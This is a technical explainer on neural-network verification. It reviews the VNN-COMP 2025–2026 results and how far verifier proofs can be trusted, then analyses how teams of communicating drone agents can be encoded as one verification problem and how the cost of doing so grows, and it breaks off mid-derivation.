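In 2025 the developers added a step called Clip-and-Verify, which cuts away any part of a region that is already proved and recomputes tighter bounds on what remains. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the developers' estimate that this more than halved total running time on one family of control problems. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass its bounds to a general-purpose optimiser that finishes the search.

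### Splitting inputs or ReLUs

Halving an input's range can tighten the bounds on every neuron at once, whereas splitting a ReLU directly fixes only that ReLU. Input splitting also works for any activation function. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so dividing each range into eight gives 8<sup>5</sup> = 32,768 boxes, which a GPU can process quickly. A small colour photograph has 3,072 inputs, so halving each range would give 2<sup>3072</sup> boxes, a number with 925 digits. Splitting only some of the pixels doesn't help much, since a single pixel usually has little effect.

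Input splitting therefore suits networks with few inputs, even if they have many neurons, and ReLU splitting suits image classifiers, especially if few of their ReLUs are unstable. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, roughly follows this rule by splitting inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger ReLU networks.

### How the 2026 competition worked

VNN-COMP 2026 provides the best recent evidence of what these methods can do. The organisers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July. Eleven teams submitted thirteen tools, all of which the organisers ran on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Teams could choose a machine with 64 processor cores and no GPU, or one of two machines that each had one GPU. Ten of the tools ran on a machine with a 24-gigabyte GPU.

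The proposer of each benchmark set a time limit for every property, and the limits for one benchmark were meant to total at most six hours. In the main track, which contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, the average limit ranged from 20 seconds for some small text classifiers to 20 minutes for the largest image classifier. Tools received no extra points for finishing early. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points received a score of 100 and the others received proportional scores, so a benchmark with 12 properties counted as much as one with 1,080.

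The main track had 24 benchmarks, 467 networks and 3,373 properties, for a maximum score of 2,400. These are the first five tools, along with a deliberately simple one that came ninth:

| Tool | Score | Reported as proved | Violations found | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
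| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94 percent of the properties. Almost a third of them came from the text classifiers, though, and it settled every one of those. On the other benchmarks, its share was 91 percent.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It received no penalties.

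Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of how much branching adds. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample, computes linear bounds with optimised slopes, and stops without branching if neither settles the property. It found 85 percent as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27 percent as many proofs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and some benchmarks had left out properties that simple bounds can prove. Still, on ACAS Xu, where nobody had filtered the properties this way, it proved only 54 of the 139 that hold.

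### How far to trust the proofs

The competition does not require tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check. A tool that falsely claims a property holds loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample or the organisers know the answer in advance.

One entrant, SobolBox, shows this weakness clearly. It samples many inputs, estimates the range of the outputs, and reports that a property holds if the estimated range looks safe. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", yet they earned full credit for 115 ACAS Xu properties. NNV can also fall back on a method with only probabilistic guarantees.

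A more important case is the benchmark of vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on the architecture behind most language models. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN, in second place, reported 123. ACT may be better at these networks, but a faulty verifier could also report proofs of every property without being caught, because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all properties with known counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark may not expose soundness problems. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. In 2024 the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou was unsound on vision transformers, because the commercial optimiser it relied on could report "infeasible" when a counterexample existed.

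SoundnessBench is one of two benchmarks meant to catch such errors. Some of its properties have counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty there, and NeuralSAT received eight. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to make tools supply proofs.

### Easy and hard benchmarks

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on eleven of the 24 benchmarks. "Inputs" is the number of inputs that can vary.

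| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
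| CORA image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Challenging Certified Training | – | 3,072 or more | 27 | 11 | 22 |

A verifier can settle many properties while proving few, because disproving a property also settles it. α,β-CROWN settled 84 percent of the CORA properties, mainly because most of them are false. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers, which round their internal values to plus or minus one.

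These percentages also don't measure how often verification would succeed on networks in general, because the benchmark designers chose many properties for their difficulty. They left out of the CIFAR-100 benchmark every image for which plain linear bounds were enough. The 60 properties in Challenging Certified Training include 18 that the designers chose because α,β-CROWN had failed to settle them in 1,000 seconds.

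#### ACAS Xu after nine years

The competition tests the ten original ACAS Xu properties, the first four of them on all 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT settled all 186 cases. α,β-CROWN usually found violations in about a third of a second and proofs in one to three seconds, although one proof took 12.9 seconds. These times exclude about 5.6 seconds for starting the program. In 2017, Reluplex averaged more than two and a half hours per proof for φ1 and timed out on four networks.

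Some of this improvement comes from better hardware, and the three tools' answers don't come with checked proofs. But ACAS Xu is no longer a demanding test of single-network verification, so the 2017 times are a poor basis for estimating what is feasible for a team of agents.

### Comparison with 2025

The 2025 competition used almost the same rules and the same choice of machines. Kaulen and colleagues list 16 benchmarks in its main track, and all 16 were used again in 2026. The organisers added a new one, Challenging Certified Training, and the participants voted to move seven more up from the secondary track, including VGG-16, the vision transformers and the quadrotor problems.

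α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 properties in 2025 and 3,164 in 2026, but mostly because there were more to settle. Its score was 98 percent of the maximum in both years. This says little about progress, because each score is relative to the best tool of the year. PyRAT's share also barely changed, at 77 and 76 percent, while NeuralSAT's fell from 89 to 72 percent, partly because its penalties reduced its scores on two benchmarks to zero. The organisers would like to add benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year, but for now the overall scores can't do this.

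Marabou, the best-known descendant of Reluplex, came third in 2024 but does not appear in either later ranking. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT also use branch and bound, so Marabou's absence does not show that exact search has failed. The organisers of both competitions conclude that the best tools now combine linear bounds, branch and bound, and GPUs.

### Why parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty

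The largest network in the main track, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and PyRAT proved 15 of its 18 properties. The quadrotor network has 275 parameters, and PyRAT settled only 8 of its 80 properties, all by finding violations. One reason is probably the size of the input regions. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow changes to only a single pixel, whereas each quadrotor property covers a whole ring-shaped region of the drone's possible states. PyRAT also had about 20 minutes for each VGG-16 property but less than half a minute for each quadrotor property.

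Training can matter more than either size or perturbation. Before the competition, the designer of Challenging Certified Training ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The four CIFAR-10 networks came in two widths, and training had prepared each for a particular perturbation:

| Network | Perturbation per pixel | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Timed out |
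|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

There were far fewer timeouts at 8/255 than at 2/255, although a larger perturbation would be expected to make verification harder. This is partly because the networks trained for 8/255 misclassify more images, and a misclassified image needs no search. But even among correctly classified images, the timeout rate for the standard width falls from about 8 to 2 percent. Training for the larger perturbation presumably left fewer unstable ReLUs, but accuracy was much lower. The wider network timed out more than twice as often as the standard one in the first pair of rows, but width made no difference in the second.

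#### Same function, more unstable ReLUs

The clearest test is to change the number of unstable ReLUs without changing what the network computes. A program called ReluSplitter does this by making some of a network's stable ReLUs unstable while keeping the output the same for every input. The same properties hold, but they become harder to prove. For the competition, ReluSplitter's developers applied it to ACAS Xu networks and several image classifiers, and allowed three times as long for the rewritten versions. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 properties, whereas SuperSimple, which can't split, proved 28 of the 96 that hold.

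#### Few inputs

Two-level lattice networks can have 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools settled all 32 of their properties. The CIFAR-100 classifiers have at most 3.8 million parameters but 3,072 inputs, and the best tool left a fifth of their properties undecided. The parameter counts exaggerate this contrast because most weights in the lattice networks are zero. The image generators are a better comparison, with five inputs and up to 68 million parameters. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of their 21 properties.

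### The distance from the largest deployed models

VGG-16, which dates from 2014, has 138 million parameters, while commercial language models have billions. At two bytes each, 12 billion parameters would fill the 24-gigabyte GPU that most tools used, leaving no memory for the verifier's bounds.

Architecture may be a bigger obstacle than size. Transformers multiply internal values together and apply functions that are harder to relax than a ReLU. The vision transformer benchmark therefore uses small networks, with two or three layers, three attention heads (the components that relate different parts of the input) and fewer than 80,000 parameters. It also replaces one standard component with another. Even with a perturbation of a single brightness step, α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 properties undecided.

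The text classifiers use a large language model without verifying it. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 ReLUs classifies the list, for example to recognise users who ask a chatbot whether it is human. In the competition, each proof covers only the small network, for inputs inside a box around the numbers for one sentence and a set of automatically generated paraphrases. If a user phrases the question in a way that falls outside the box, the proof doesn't apply.

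## Encoding communicating agents as one problem, and how exact search grows

A verifier built for single networks can also check a team of agents encoded as a single problem. This encoding is possible in principle for a fixed number of steps, because networks that pass numbers to each other for T steps form one large computation without loops. The practical difficulties are the size of that computation and the parts that a ReLU solver can't represent exactly.

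### Two copies in one query

Katz and colleagues used part of this construction in 2017 to define global robustness. Their query contains two copies of one network, with separate inputs x₁ and x₂, and looks for a pair of inputs such that

$$\|x_1 - x_2\|_\infty \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad |p_1 - p_2| > \varepsilon,$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the values of the same output in the two copies. If no such pair exists for any output, then changing any input by up to δ moves each output by at most ε.

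They succeeded only on small networks, which they attribute both to the second copy and to inputs that can lie anywhere rather than in a small neighbourhood. A larger input region alone can slow Reluplex enormously, so the global result is weak evidence of how much a second copy slows it. The two copies also never affect each other, whereas in a team one network's output becomes part of another's input.

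### Building the joint problem

Two drones on a line illustrate the construction. Drone 1 starts at a position p₁ between 0 and 1, and drone 2 at a position p₂ between 1.5 and 3. Each sends its position to the other as a message and has a network with a single ReLU that decides how far to move towards the other drone. The aim is to prove that they never come within 0.4 of each other.

1. **Copy the networks.** Each agent gets its own set of variables at each time step. Agents may share the same weights, but their ReLUs can be in different states, so they can't share variables.
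2. **Connect the messages.** An equation sets each message that an agent receives equal to the one that another agent sent. If there are R rounds of messages per step, this happens R times.
3. **Add the environment.** Further equations turn the current state and the agents' actions into the next state.
4. **Unroll.** The next state becomes the input to a new set of copies, until there are T sets.
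5. **State the forbidden outcome.** The solver then looks for a starting state that leads to it.

For one time step, the result is

$$
\begin{aligned}
m_1 &= p_1, & m_2 &= p_2,\\
a_1 &= \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m_2 - p_1 - 1), & a_2 &= \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p_2 - m_1 - 1),\\
p_1' &= p_1 + a_1, & p_2' &= p_2 - a_2,\\
p_2' - p_1' &\le 0.4.
\end{aligned}
$$

If g is the gap between the drones, both ReLUs receive g − 1. The new gap is g − ReLU(g − 1), which is the smaller of g and 1. The gap starts at 0.5 or more, so it stays at 0.5 or more. The constraints therefore have no solution, and the property holds.

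The proof depends on the equations for the messages. If the verifier instead allowed any message between 0 and 3, then with the drones at 1 and 1.5, drone 1 could receive "3" and move by 0.5 while drone 2 received "0" and moved by 0.25. They would pass through each other. This is a false alarm, because drone 2 would never send "3" from 1.5 and drone 1 would never send "0" from 1.

#### Handing the problem to a solver

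Reluplex would keep each ReLU as a rule to repair during the search. The main alternative is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It gives each ReLU an extra variable δ that is either 0 or 1. For a ReLU with input x between l and u and output y, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, use the constraints

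$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u\,\delta, \qquad y \le x - l\,(1-\delta).$$

If δ is 1, these constraints force y to equal x, and the ReLU is active. If δ is 0, they force y to be 0 and x to be at most 0. The program for a whole network grows only in proportion to the network's size, but solvers usually take longer when the bounds l and u are loose.

*Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) builds this kind of program for a single agent in a closed loop. Each time step adds another copy of the network and environment constraints, and the solver searches for a starting state that leads to a forbidden state after exactly T steps. For a team of N agents, each step must include N networks and the equations for the messages between them.

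The environment must also be piecewise linear, meaning that it follows a different linear rule in each of a finite number of regions. Akintunde and colleagues used a pendulum as a test case, but its motion involves a sine, which is not piecewise linear. They trained small networks to approximate the non-linear parts, so their proofs cover the approximation rather than the pendulum. They warn that approximation errors matter more over longer horizons.

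Movement on a grid needs no such approximation, but choosing a move adds cases. If a drone's network scores five possible moves and the drone takes the highest-scoring one, the solver has to consider up to five outcomes per drone per step. The next position jumps from one cell to another when the highest-scoring move changes, so ReLUs alone can't express it.

The team property adds little to the size of the problem. Five drones form ten pairs, so "no two drones collide within ten steps" rules out 100 outcomes, one for each pair at each step. The solver can search for these outcomes in 100 separate queries or in a single query that joins them with "or".

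### Several networks in one specification

Users have been able to write such problems directly in VNN-LIB, the standard specification language, since 2026. The formal grammar in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) lets a query declare one network per agent and apply each network once per time step. The new version also supports networks with several inputs and outputs, and gives access to hidden layers, which would let a specification refer to an internal message.

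According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a VNN-LIB 2.0 version. The tools could read most of these files and used the 1.0 version when a file contained a construct they didn't support. A team specification with several networks would have no direct equivalent in 1.0.

Users could already state team problems in the old language, though less conveniently, by merging the copies, the message connections and a suitable environment into one large network file and writing an ordinary specification for it. The new language makes these problems easier to state and share between tools, but the solver still has to deal with every copy.

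### Which kinds of messages fit a ReLU encoding

In the toy example, each drone passes on a number unchanged. Real systems perform more complex operations on their messages, and some of these are much harder to encode than others.

| How the receiver uses messages | Exact encoding with linear constraints and ReLUs | Extra cases |
|---|---|---|
| Averages continuous messages from a fixed set of senders | yes | none |
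| Weights messages by attention | no, because it multiplies variables | – |
| Receives one of K codes from each sender | only with a choice between codes | up to K per message |
| Hears only agents within range | only with a choice for each pair of agents | up to 2 per pair |

Farooq and Iqbal studied drones that use the last three together.

#### Averages

CommNet, one of the systems Farooq and Iqbal compare with their own, averages continuous messages. If agent i always hears all the others, it receives

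$$\bar m_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} m_j.$$

This is a weighted sum with fixed weights, like the sums inside a network. It fits into Reluplex's tableau or a MILP as an ordinary equation and adds no ReLUs. DeepPoly can also handle it exactly.

#### Attention

With attention, agent i receives the sum over j of α<sub>ij</sub>z<sub>j</sub>, where z<sub>j</sub> is agent j's message and α<sub>ij</sub> is its weight. A learned calculation produces the weight, so it varies with the situation. The message can vary too, so their product isn't linear. The calculation usually also involves exponentials, which are nonlinear.

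Reluplex can't represent such a product, and a verifier that supports products has to relax them. Suppose α and z both lie between 0 and 1. The tightest linear bounds are

$$\max(0,\ \alpha + z - 1) \;\le\; \alpha z \;\le\; \min(\alpha, z).$$

When both factors are 0.5, the product is 0.25, but the bounds allow anything from 0 to 0.5. Halving both ranges cuts the maximum error to a quarter, so branch and bound can still prove properties that hold with some margin. But no finite number of splits makes the bounds exact everywhere, whereas a ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split.

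For their decision trees, Farooq and Iqbal replaced attention with a lookup table. It takes one of 20 distance ranges and one of 128 message codes, and returns one of four attention levels. The table matched the trained network on 96.2 percent of a separate set of situations. This may be good enough for an approximate model, but a proof about the table would not apply to the original network.

#### Codes

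Farooq and Iqbal's drones use vector quantisation. The network produces a list of numbers v, compares it with K fixed lists c₁ to c<sub>K</sub> (the codebook), and sends the number of the closest one. Squared distances look like a problem for a linear solver, but the squares of v cancel when it compares two entries. Entry j is at least as close as entry k if

$$2\,(c_k - c_j)\cdot v \;\le\; \|c_k\|^2 - \|c_j\|^2.$$

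This is linear in v. With 128 codes, 127 of these inequalities describe exactly when the network sends a given code, apart from ties. Once the solver has picked a code, the message is a constant.

The jumps between codes are harder to handle. If the codebook has only the entries 0 and 1, a value of 0.49 is sent as 0 and a value of 0.51 as 1. A ReLU network cannot reproduce this step exactly, because its output is continuous. The encoding must represent the choice of code explicitly, either as K alternatives joined by "or" or as K binary variables of which exactly one is 1. Reluplex could accept the first form in principle, because it works inside an SMT solver whose SAT engine handles logical alternatives.

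Farooq and Iqbal found discrete messages easier to verify than continuous ones, but they checked decision trees with a finite-state model checker. Averaged continuous messages are the simplest case for a ReLU solver.

#### Links that depend on distance

A drone with a limited communication range receives messages from different neighbours as the team moves. The encoding therefore needs a variable e<sub>ij</sub> for each pair of drones, equal to 1 if the two are in range and 0 if not. The product of e<sub>ij</sub> and a message is easier to encode than the product in attention because e<sub>ij</sub> has only two possible values. A MILP can express this product with the same kind of constraints as a ReLU.

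However, the condition for being in range may not be linear. In continuous space, "within a distance of 8" describes a disc, which linear inequalities can only approximate. The condition is easier to encode on a grid, because the solver can treat each horizontal offset as a separate case. For example, if two drones are five columns apart, they are in range when they are at most six rows apart.

If the receiver averages the messages it receives from its neighbours, the divisor also changes with the links. The divisor is constant within each pattern of links, so the calculation remains piecewise linear.

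### Joint states and activation patterns

The 20-by-20 grid gives each drone 400 possible positions. In Farooq and Iqbal's finite-state model, each drone also has nine possible velocities and 128 possible messages, which makes 460,800 states per drone. Five drones have about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> combinations of states, not counting the targets. An explicit-state model checker has to visit every combination the team can reach.

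Reluplex never lists states, so the number of starting positions doesn't affect the size of its encoding. The encoding could even allow every real-valued position in a range. This is sound, but a counterexample might then lie between two grid cells.

What Reluplex may have to search through is the activation patterns. Each of N agents has n ReLUs, and there are T copies of its network, so the joint problem has N·T·n ReLUs and up to

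$$2^{N \cdot T \cdot n}$$

activation patterns. Five agents with networks the size of ACAS Xu's, over ten steps, have 5 × 10 × 300 = 15,000 ReLUs. The number 2<sup>15,000</sup> has 4,516 digits. If every agent runs its whole network again in each of R message rounds, the exponent grows by a factor of R.

The two counts respond to different changes. Starting from five drones on a 20-by-20 grid:

| Change | Joint states | ReLUs in the joint problem |
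|---|---|---|
| Use a 40-by-40 grid | 1,024 times as many | unchanged |
| Double the size of each network | unchanged | twice as many |
| Double the number of time steps | unchanged, except for any clock | twice as many |
| Add a sixth drone | 460,800 times as many | 1.2 times as many |

A finer grid can make explicit-state model checking impractical by adding states, but it doesn't enlarge Reluplex's encoding. A bigger network enlarges the encoding but adds no states, and the model checker only has to run the network on each state.

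Doubling the number of ReLUs squares the maximum number of activation patterns. Going from ten steps to the 200 steps of a full episode would give 300,000 ReLUs.

### What communication adds

Messages and links bring choices of their own. If each agent sends one of K codes, there are up to K<sup>N</sup> joint messages per step, which is 128<sup>5</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>10</sup>, for the five drones. There are also N(N − 1)/2 pairs, each either in range or not, so there are up to

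$$2^{N(N-1)/2}$$

patterns of links. For five drones, this is 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024.

These numbers are large, but far smaller than the number of activation patterns. A choice among 128 codes is equivalent to seven yes-or-no choices, so over ten steps the codes add the equivalent of 350 ReLUs to a problem that already has 15,000. The links add the equivalent of another 100. Together they raise the worst-case exponent by about 3 percent, from 15,000 to 15,450, but this still multiplies the number of cases by up to 2<sup>450</sup>.

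Communication probably does more harm by making the agents depend on one another. If the five drones could neither hear nor see each other, whether drones 1 and 2 collide would depend only on those two, and a verifier could check each pair separately. That would give ten problems with 6,000 ReLUs each, and at worst 10 × 2<sup>6,000</sup> patterns instead of 2<sup>15,000</sup>. Once the drones communicate, a message from drone 3 can make drone 1 steer into drone 2, so an exact check of that pair has to include drone 3 and every drone that drone 3 listens to.

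Observation can also create this coupling. Farooq and Iqbal's drones also observe how many neighbours they have, so they would affect one another even without radios. A team whose members fully observe one another may be just as hard to separate as one that communicates.

### Why the worst case can be far from the real number

All of these counts are upper limits. The two drones on a line have 20 ReLUs over ten steps, which allows 1,048,576 activation patterns, but only two occur. If the initial gap is more than 1, both ReLUs are active in the first step and inactive afterwards. Otherwise, all 20 are inactive. A real team won't be this simple, but many combinations will still be impossible. Similarly, if three drones fly in a line and the outer two can hear each other, the middle one can hear both, which rules out some patterns of links.

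A larger starting region also makes more ReLUs unstable. If the verifier considers a single starting state and nothing in the environment is random, every ReLU is fixed as either active or inactive, and the proof amounts to running the simulation once.

Unrolling adds no free inputs, because the starting state determines every message and later state. The limit of about w<sup>hd</sup> linear regions, for d inputs and h hidden layers of w neurons, therefore applies to the whole team. In the example with continuous messages, five networks side by side give layers of 250 neurons, ten steps give 60 layers, and the starting positions of five drones give ten inputs. The limit is then about 250<sup>600</sup>, or 10<sup>1,439</sup>, regions. This is far fewer than the 2<sup>15,000</sup> (about 10<sup>4,515</sup>) activation patterns, but still far too many for a method that checks regions one by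 one.

In the pendulum experiment by Akintunde and colleagues, each step added 246 variables that had to be 0 or 1, so the worst case grew by a factor of 2<sup>246</sup> per step. But the solving time only about tripled per step on average, from 0.06 seconds for one step to between 77 and 150 seconds for eight, so the solver evidently ruled out nearly all the cases early.

Tripling is still exponential growth, however. If it had continued, 20 steps would have taken between six months and three years. Solvers have improved since 2018, and one small experiment with a single agent can't establish a general rate. But it shows that solving time can grow exponentially even when the size of the problem grows only in proportion to T.

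### Complexity over a fixed number of steps

Joining several agents does not move verification into a harder complexity class, as long as the number of steps is fixed and every part is piecewise linear. To support a claim that the five drones can collide within ten steps, someone can supply the state of each ReLU, the code in each message, the links at each step and the move each drone makes. With five possible moves, this takes about 15,600 bits. Once these choices are fixed, the rest of the problem is linear, so a linear programming algorithm can quickly check whether some starting state fits them.

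The problem is therefore in NP, like the verification of one network. It is also NP-hard, because verifying one network is already NP-hard and is the special case of one agent acting for one step. Akintunde and colleagues proved NP-completeness for a single agent over a fixed number of steps. Their proof uses the reduction from the Reluplex paper, so it needs the same repairs, which are easy to apply.

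The joint problem stays in the same complexity class, but verifying it can take far longer. If the worst-case time for one network with n ReLUs is 2<sup>n</sup>, a joint problem with five times as many ReLUs has a worst case of 2<sup>5n</sup>, the fifth power of the original time.

The argument assumes that the joint problem is written out in full. If the input gives the horizon T only as a number, the evidence may be exponentially longer than the problem's description. For example, a horizon of one million steps can be written in seven digits, but encoding it takes a million copies of each network. The argument also doesn't cover attention based on exponentials, because fixing the ReLU states doesn't make such attention linear.

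### Harder questions about time and strategy

Some specifications do lead to harder classes:

| What the verifier must decide | Known complexity |
|---|---|
| Can the system reach a forbidden state within T written-out steps? | NP-complete |
| Does a bounded property about branching futures hold? | PSPACE-hard, in coNEXPTIME |
| Does a bounded property about what groups of agents can achieve hold? | PSPACE-hard, in coNEXPTIME |
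| Does the system ever reach a given state, with no time limit? | undecidable |

#### Branching futures

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues consider an environment that can respond to the same action in several ways, as when wind pushes a drone off course. A simple safety property is no harder to verify in this setting, because one sequence of gusts that leads to a violation is still a complete counterexample.

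Their specification language, a bounded form of computation tree logic (CTL), can also combine "on every path" with "on some path", as in the property that after any gust, there is still some way for the drone to be at its landing pad three steps later. Refuting this property requires finding a gust after which every possible continuation misses the pad, so a single flight that misses it isn't enough. If the environment has three possible responses at each step, there are 27 continuations over three steps and 59,049 over ten.

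Akintunde and colleagues prove that verifying such properties is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They also prove that it belongs to coNEXPTIME, the class in which, whenever a property fails, there is evidence of the failure that a computer can check in exponential time. These bounds are far apart, so the exact difficulty remains open.

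#### What groups of agents can achieve

In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2020), Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues from the same research group extended this work to several agents. The agents perceive their surroundings through neural networks and choose among permitted actions with ordinary rules. A joint state combines the local states of all agents and the environment, and all the agents act at once. An agent's next private state can depend on what every other agent did, so one could represent a message as part of an action, although the message would arrive only at the next step.

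Their properties concern strategy, for example that a pilot can ensure that two aircraft are safely apart after k steps, whatever the other pilot does. Verifying them is PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME, the same known bounds as for one agent with branching futures. The additional agents and strategic properties could still make the problem harder within these bounds, and they certainly make each instance larger.

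#### No time limit

Properties without a time limit are undecidable even for a single agent. Akintunde and colleagues prove this with a closed loop that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape of unlimited length. The loop's state stores the tape as two real numbers, one for each side of the current position, with the symbols as their digits. Moving along the tape shifts the digits by one place, which takes only piecewise-linear operations. Deciding whether the loop ever reaches a certain state therefore amounts to deciding whether a program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can always do.

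The construction needs numbers with unlimited digits. A real controller stores each number in a fixed number of bits and has finitely many states. The question is therefore decidable in principle, but there are usually far too many states to search.

Undecidability also doesn't prevent a verifier from succeeding on particular systems. Akintunde and colleagues describe a procedure that computes all the states the system can reach within one step, then within two, and so on. If an extra step adds no new states, the verifier has found every reachable state and can prove safety for all time. This would work immediately on the two drones, because after one step the gap is at most 1 and neither drone moves again, so the proof that they stay 0.4 apart holds forever. On other systems the set of reachable states may keep growing, and the procedure then never finishes.

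#### No limit on the number of agents

A proof about five drones doesn't cover six, so a designer might prefer one proof for teams of every size. A result by Sälzer and Lange in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2023) suggests that there may be no general method for finding one. They study networks that run on every node of a graph and combine messages from neighbouring nodes over a fixed number of rounds. They prove that if the graph can be any size, no algorithm can always decide whether some input graph leads to a given kind of output for the graph as a whole. The result requires sufficiently expressive node labels and enough neighbours per node.

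The problem becomes decidable if it instead concerns the output at a single node and each node has a limited number of neighbours, because a node can then receive information only from a limited part of the graph. This is encouraging for drones that each listen to a few neighbours, but Sälzer and Lange's networks classify a fixed graph, whereas drones move and change their links. A team of fixed size has only finitely many possible graphs, so Sälzer and Lange's undecidability result does not apply to it.

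## How bounds widen across agents and time steps

DeepPoly never enumerates activation patterns, so it finishes in a predictable time even on a joint problem with thousands of ReLUs, but its bounds can become too wide to prove anything. If a verifier can show only that a drone will be within 500 metres of its starting point, the result is sound but doesn't rule out a collision.

### The cost of DeepPoly on a joint network

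For one network with L layers of w neurons, DeepPoly takes on the order of w³L² operations. Placing the networks of N agents side by side and unrolling them over T steps makes the layers N times as wide and gives T times as many of them. The cost becomes

$$(Nw)^3\,(TL)^2 = N^3T^2 \cdot w^3L^2.$$

Computing bounds for one ACAS Xu network takes roughly 4.5 million operations. For five agents over ten steps, this grows by a factor of N³T² = 12,500 to about 56 billion operations, which a GPU can do in seconds. An exact search of the same problem may have to cover up to 2<sup>15,000</sup> activation patterns.

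The formula also overstates the running time, because it assumes that every neuron depends on every neuron in the layer before. One drone's neurons affect another's only where messages arrive or one drone observes the other. If the verifier skips the zero weights, each backsubstitution step replaces a neuron with about w terms instead of Nw, and the factor falls to about N²T², or 2,500. If the agents had no contact, the factor would be NT², or 500. Communication therefore makes the analysis at most about five times slower here.

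Stopping backsubstitution at the start of each time step makes the amount of computation grow in proportion to T instead of T², but in a closed loop the loss of precision can be severe.

### A rotation that separate intervals can't follow

Suppose two agents each hold a number between −1 and 1. At every step they broadcast their numbers and then update them:

$$x_1' = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad x_2' = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

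If the two numbers are the coordinates of a point, the update rotates the point 45 degrees around the origin. The square of possible starting points becomes a diamond after one step and a square again after two. No matter how long the agents run, neither number can exceed √2, or about 1.41.

Suppose a verifier analyses one step at a time and keeps only a separate interval for each agent. After one step, it correctly finds that each number lies between −1.41 and 1.41. But these intervals describe a box with twice the area of the diamond. The box includes the point where both numbers are 1.41, which can't happen because one number can reach 1.41 only when the other is 0. The next step moves this impossible point to (0, 2), so the verifier's bound is 2 when the true maximum is 1. The bound grows by a factor of √2 at every step and reaches 32 after ten steps.

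This is the wrapping effect, which *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) attributes to repeatedly over-approximating an over-approximation. Rober and How call the step-by-step calculation "concrete". A "symbolic" calculation instead expresses a later state directly in terms of the starting state. Here, substituting through two steps gives x₁″ = −x₂, which is at most 1, so the symbolic bound is exact.

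### What ReLUs add

The symbolic bound is exact because the update is linear. To see what ReLUs do to it, write each number z that an agent uses as ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). This always equals z, so the agents behave as before, but DeepPoly now has four unstable ReLUs to relax at each step. If z lies between −m and m, its rules give

$$\frac{z-m}{2} \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) \;\le\; \frac{z+m}{2}.$$

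After the first step, the bound on each number is still √2, which is correct. In the second step m is therefore √2, and

$$x_1'' \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(\frac{x_1'+\sqrt2}{2} - \frac{x_2'-\sqrt2}{2}\right) = 1 + \frac{x_1'-x_2'}{2\sqrt2}.$$

Substituting back through the first step, x₁ cancels:

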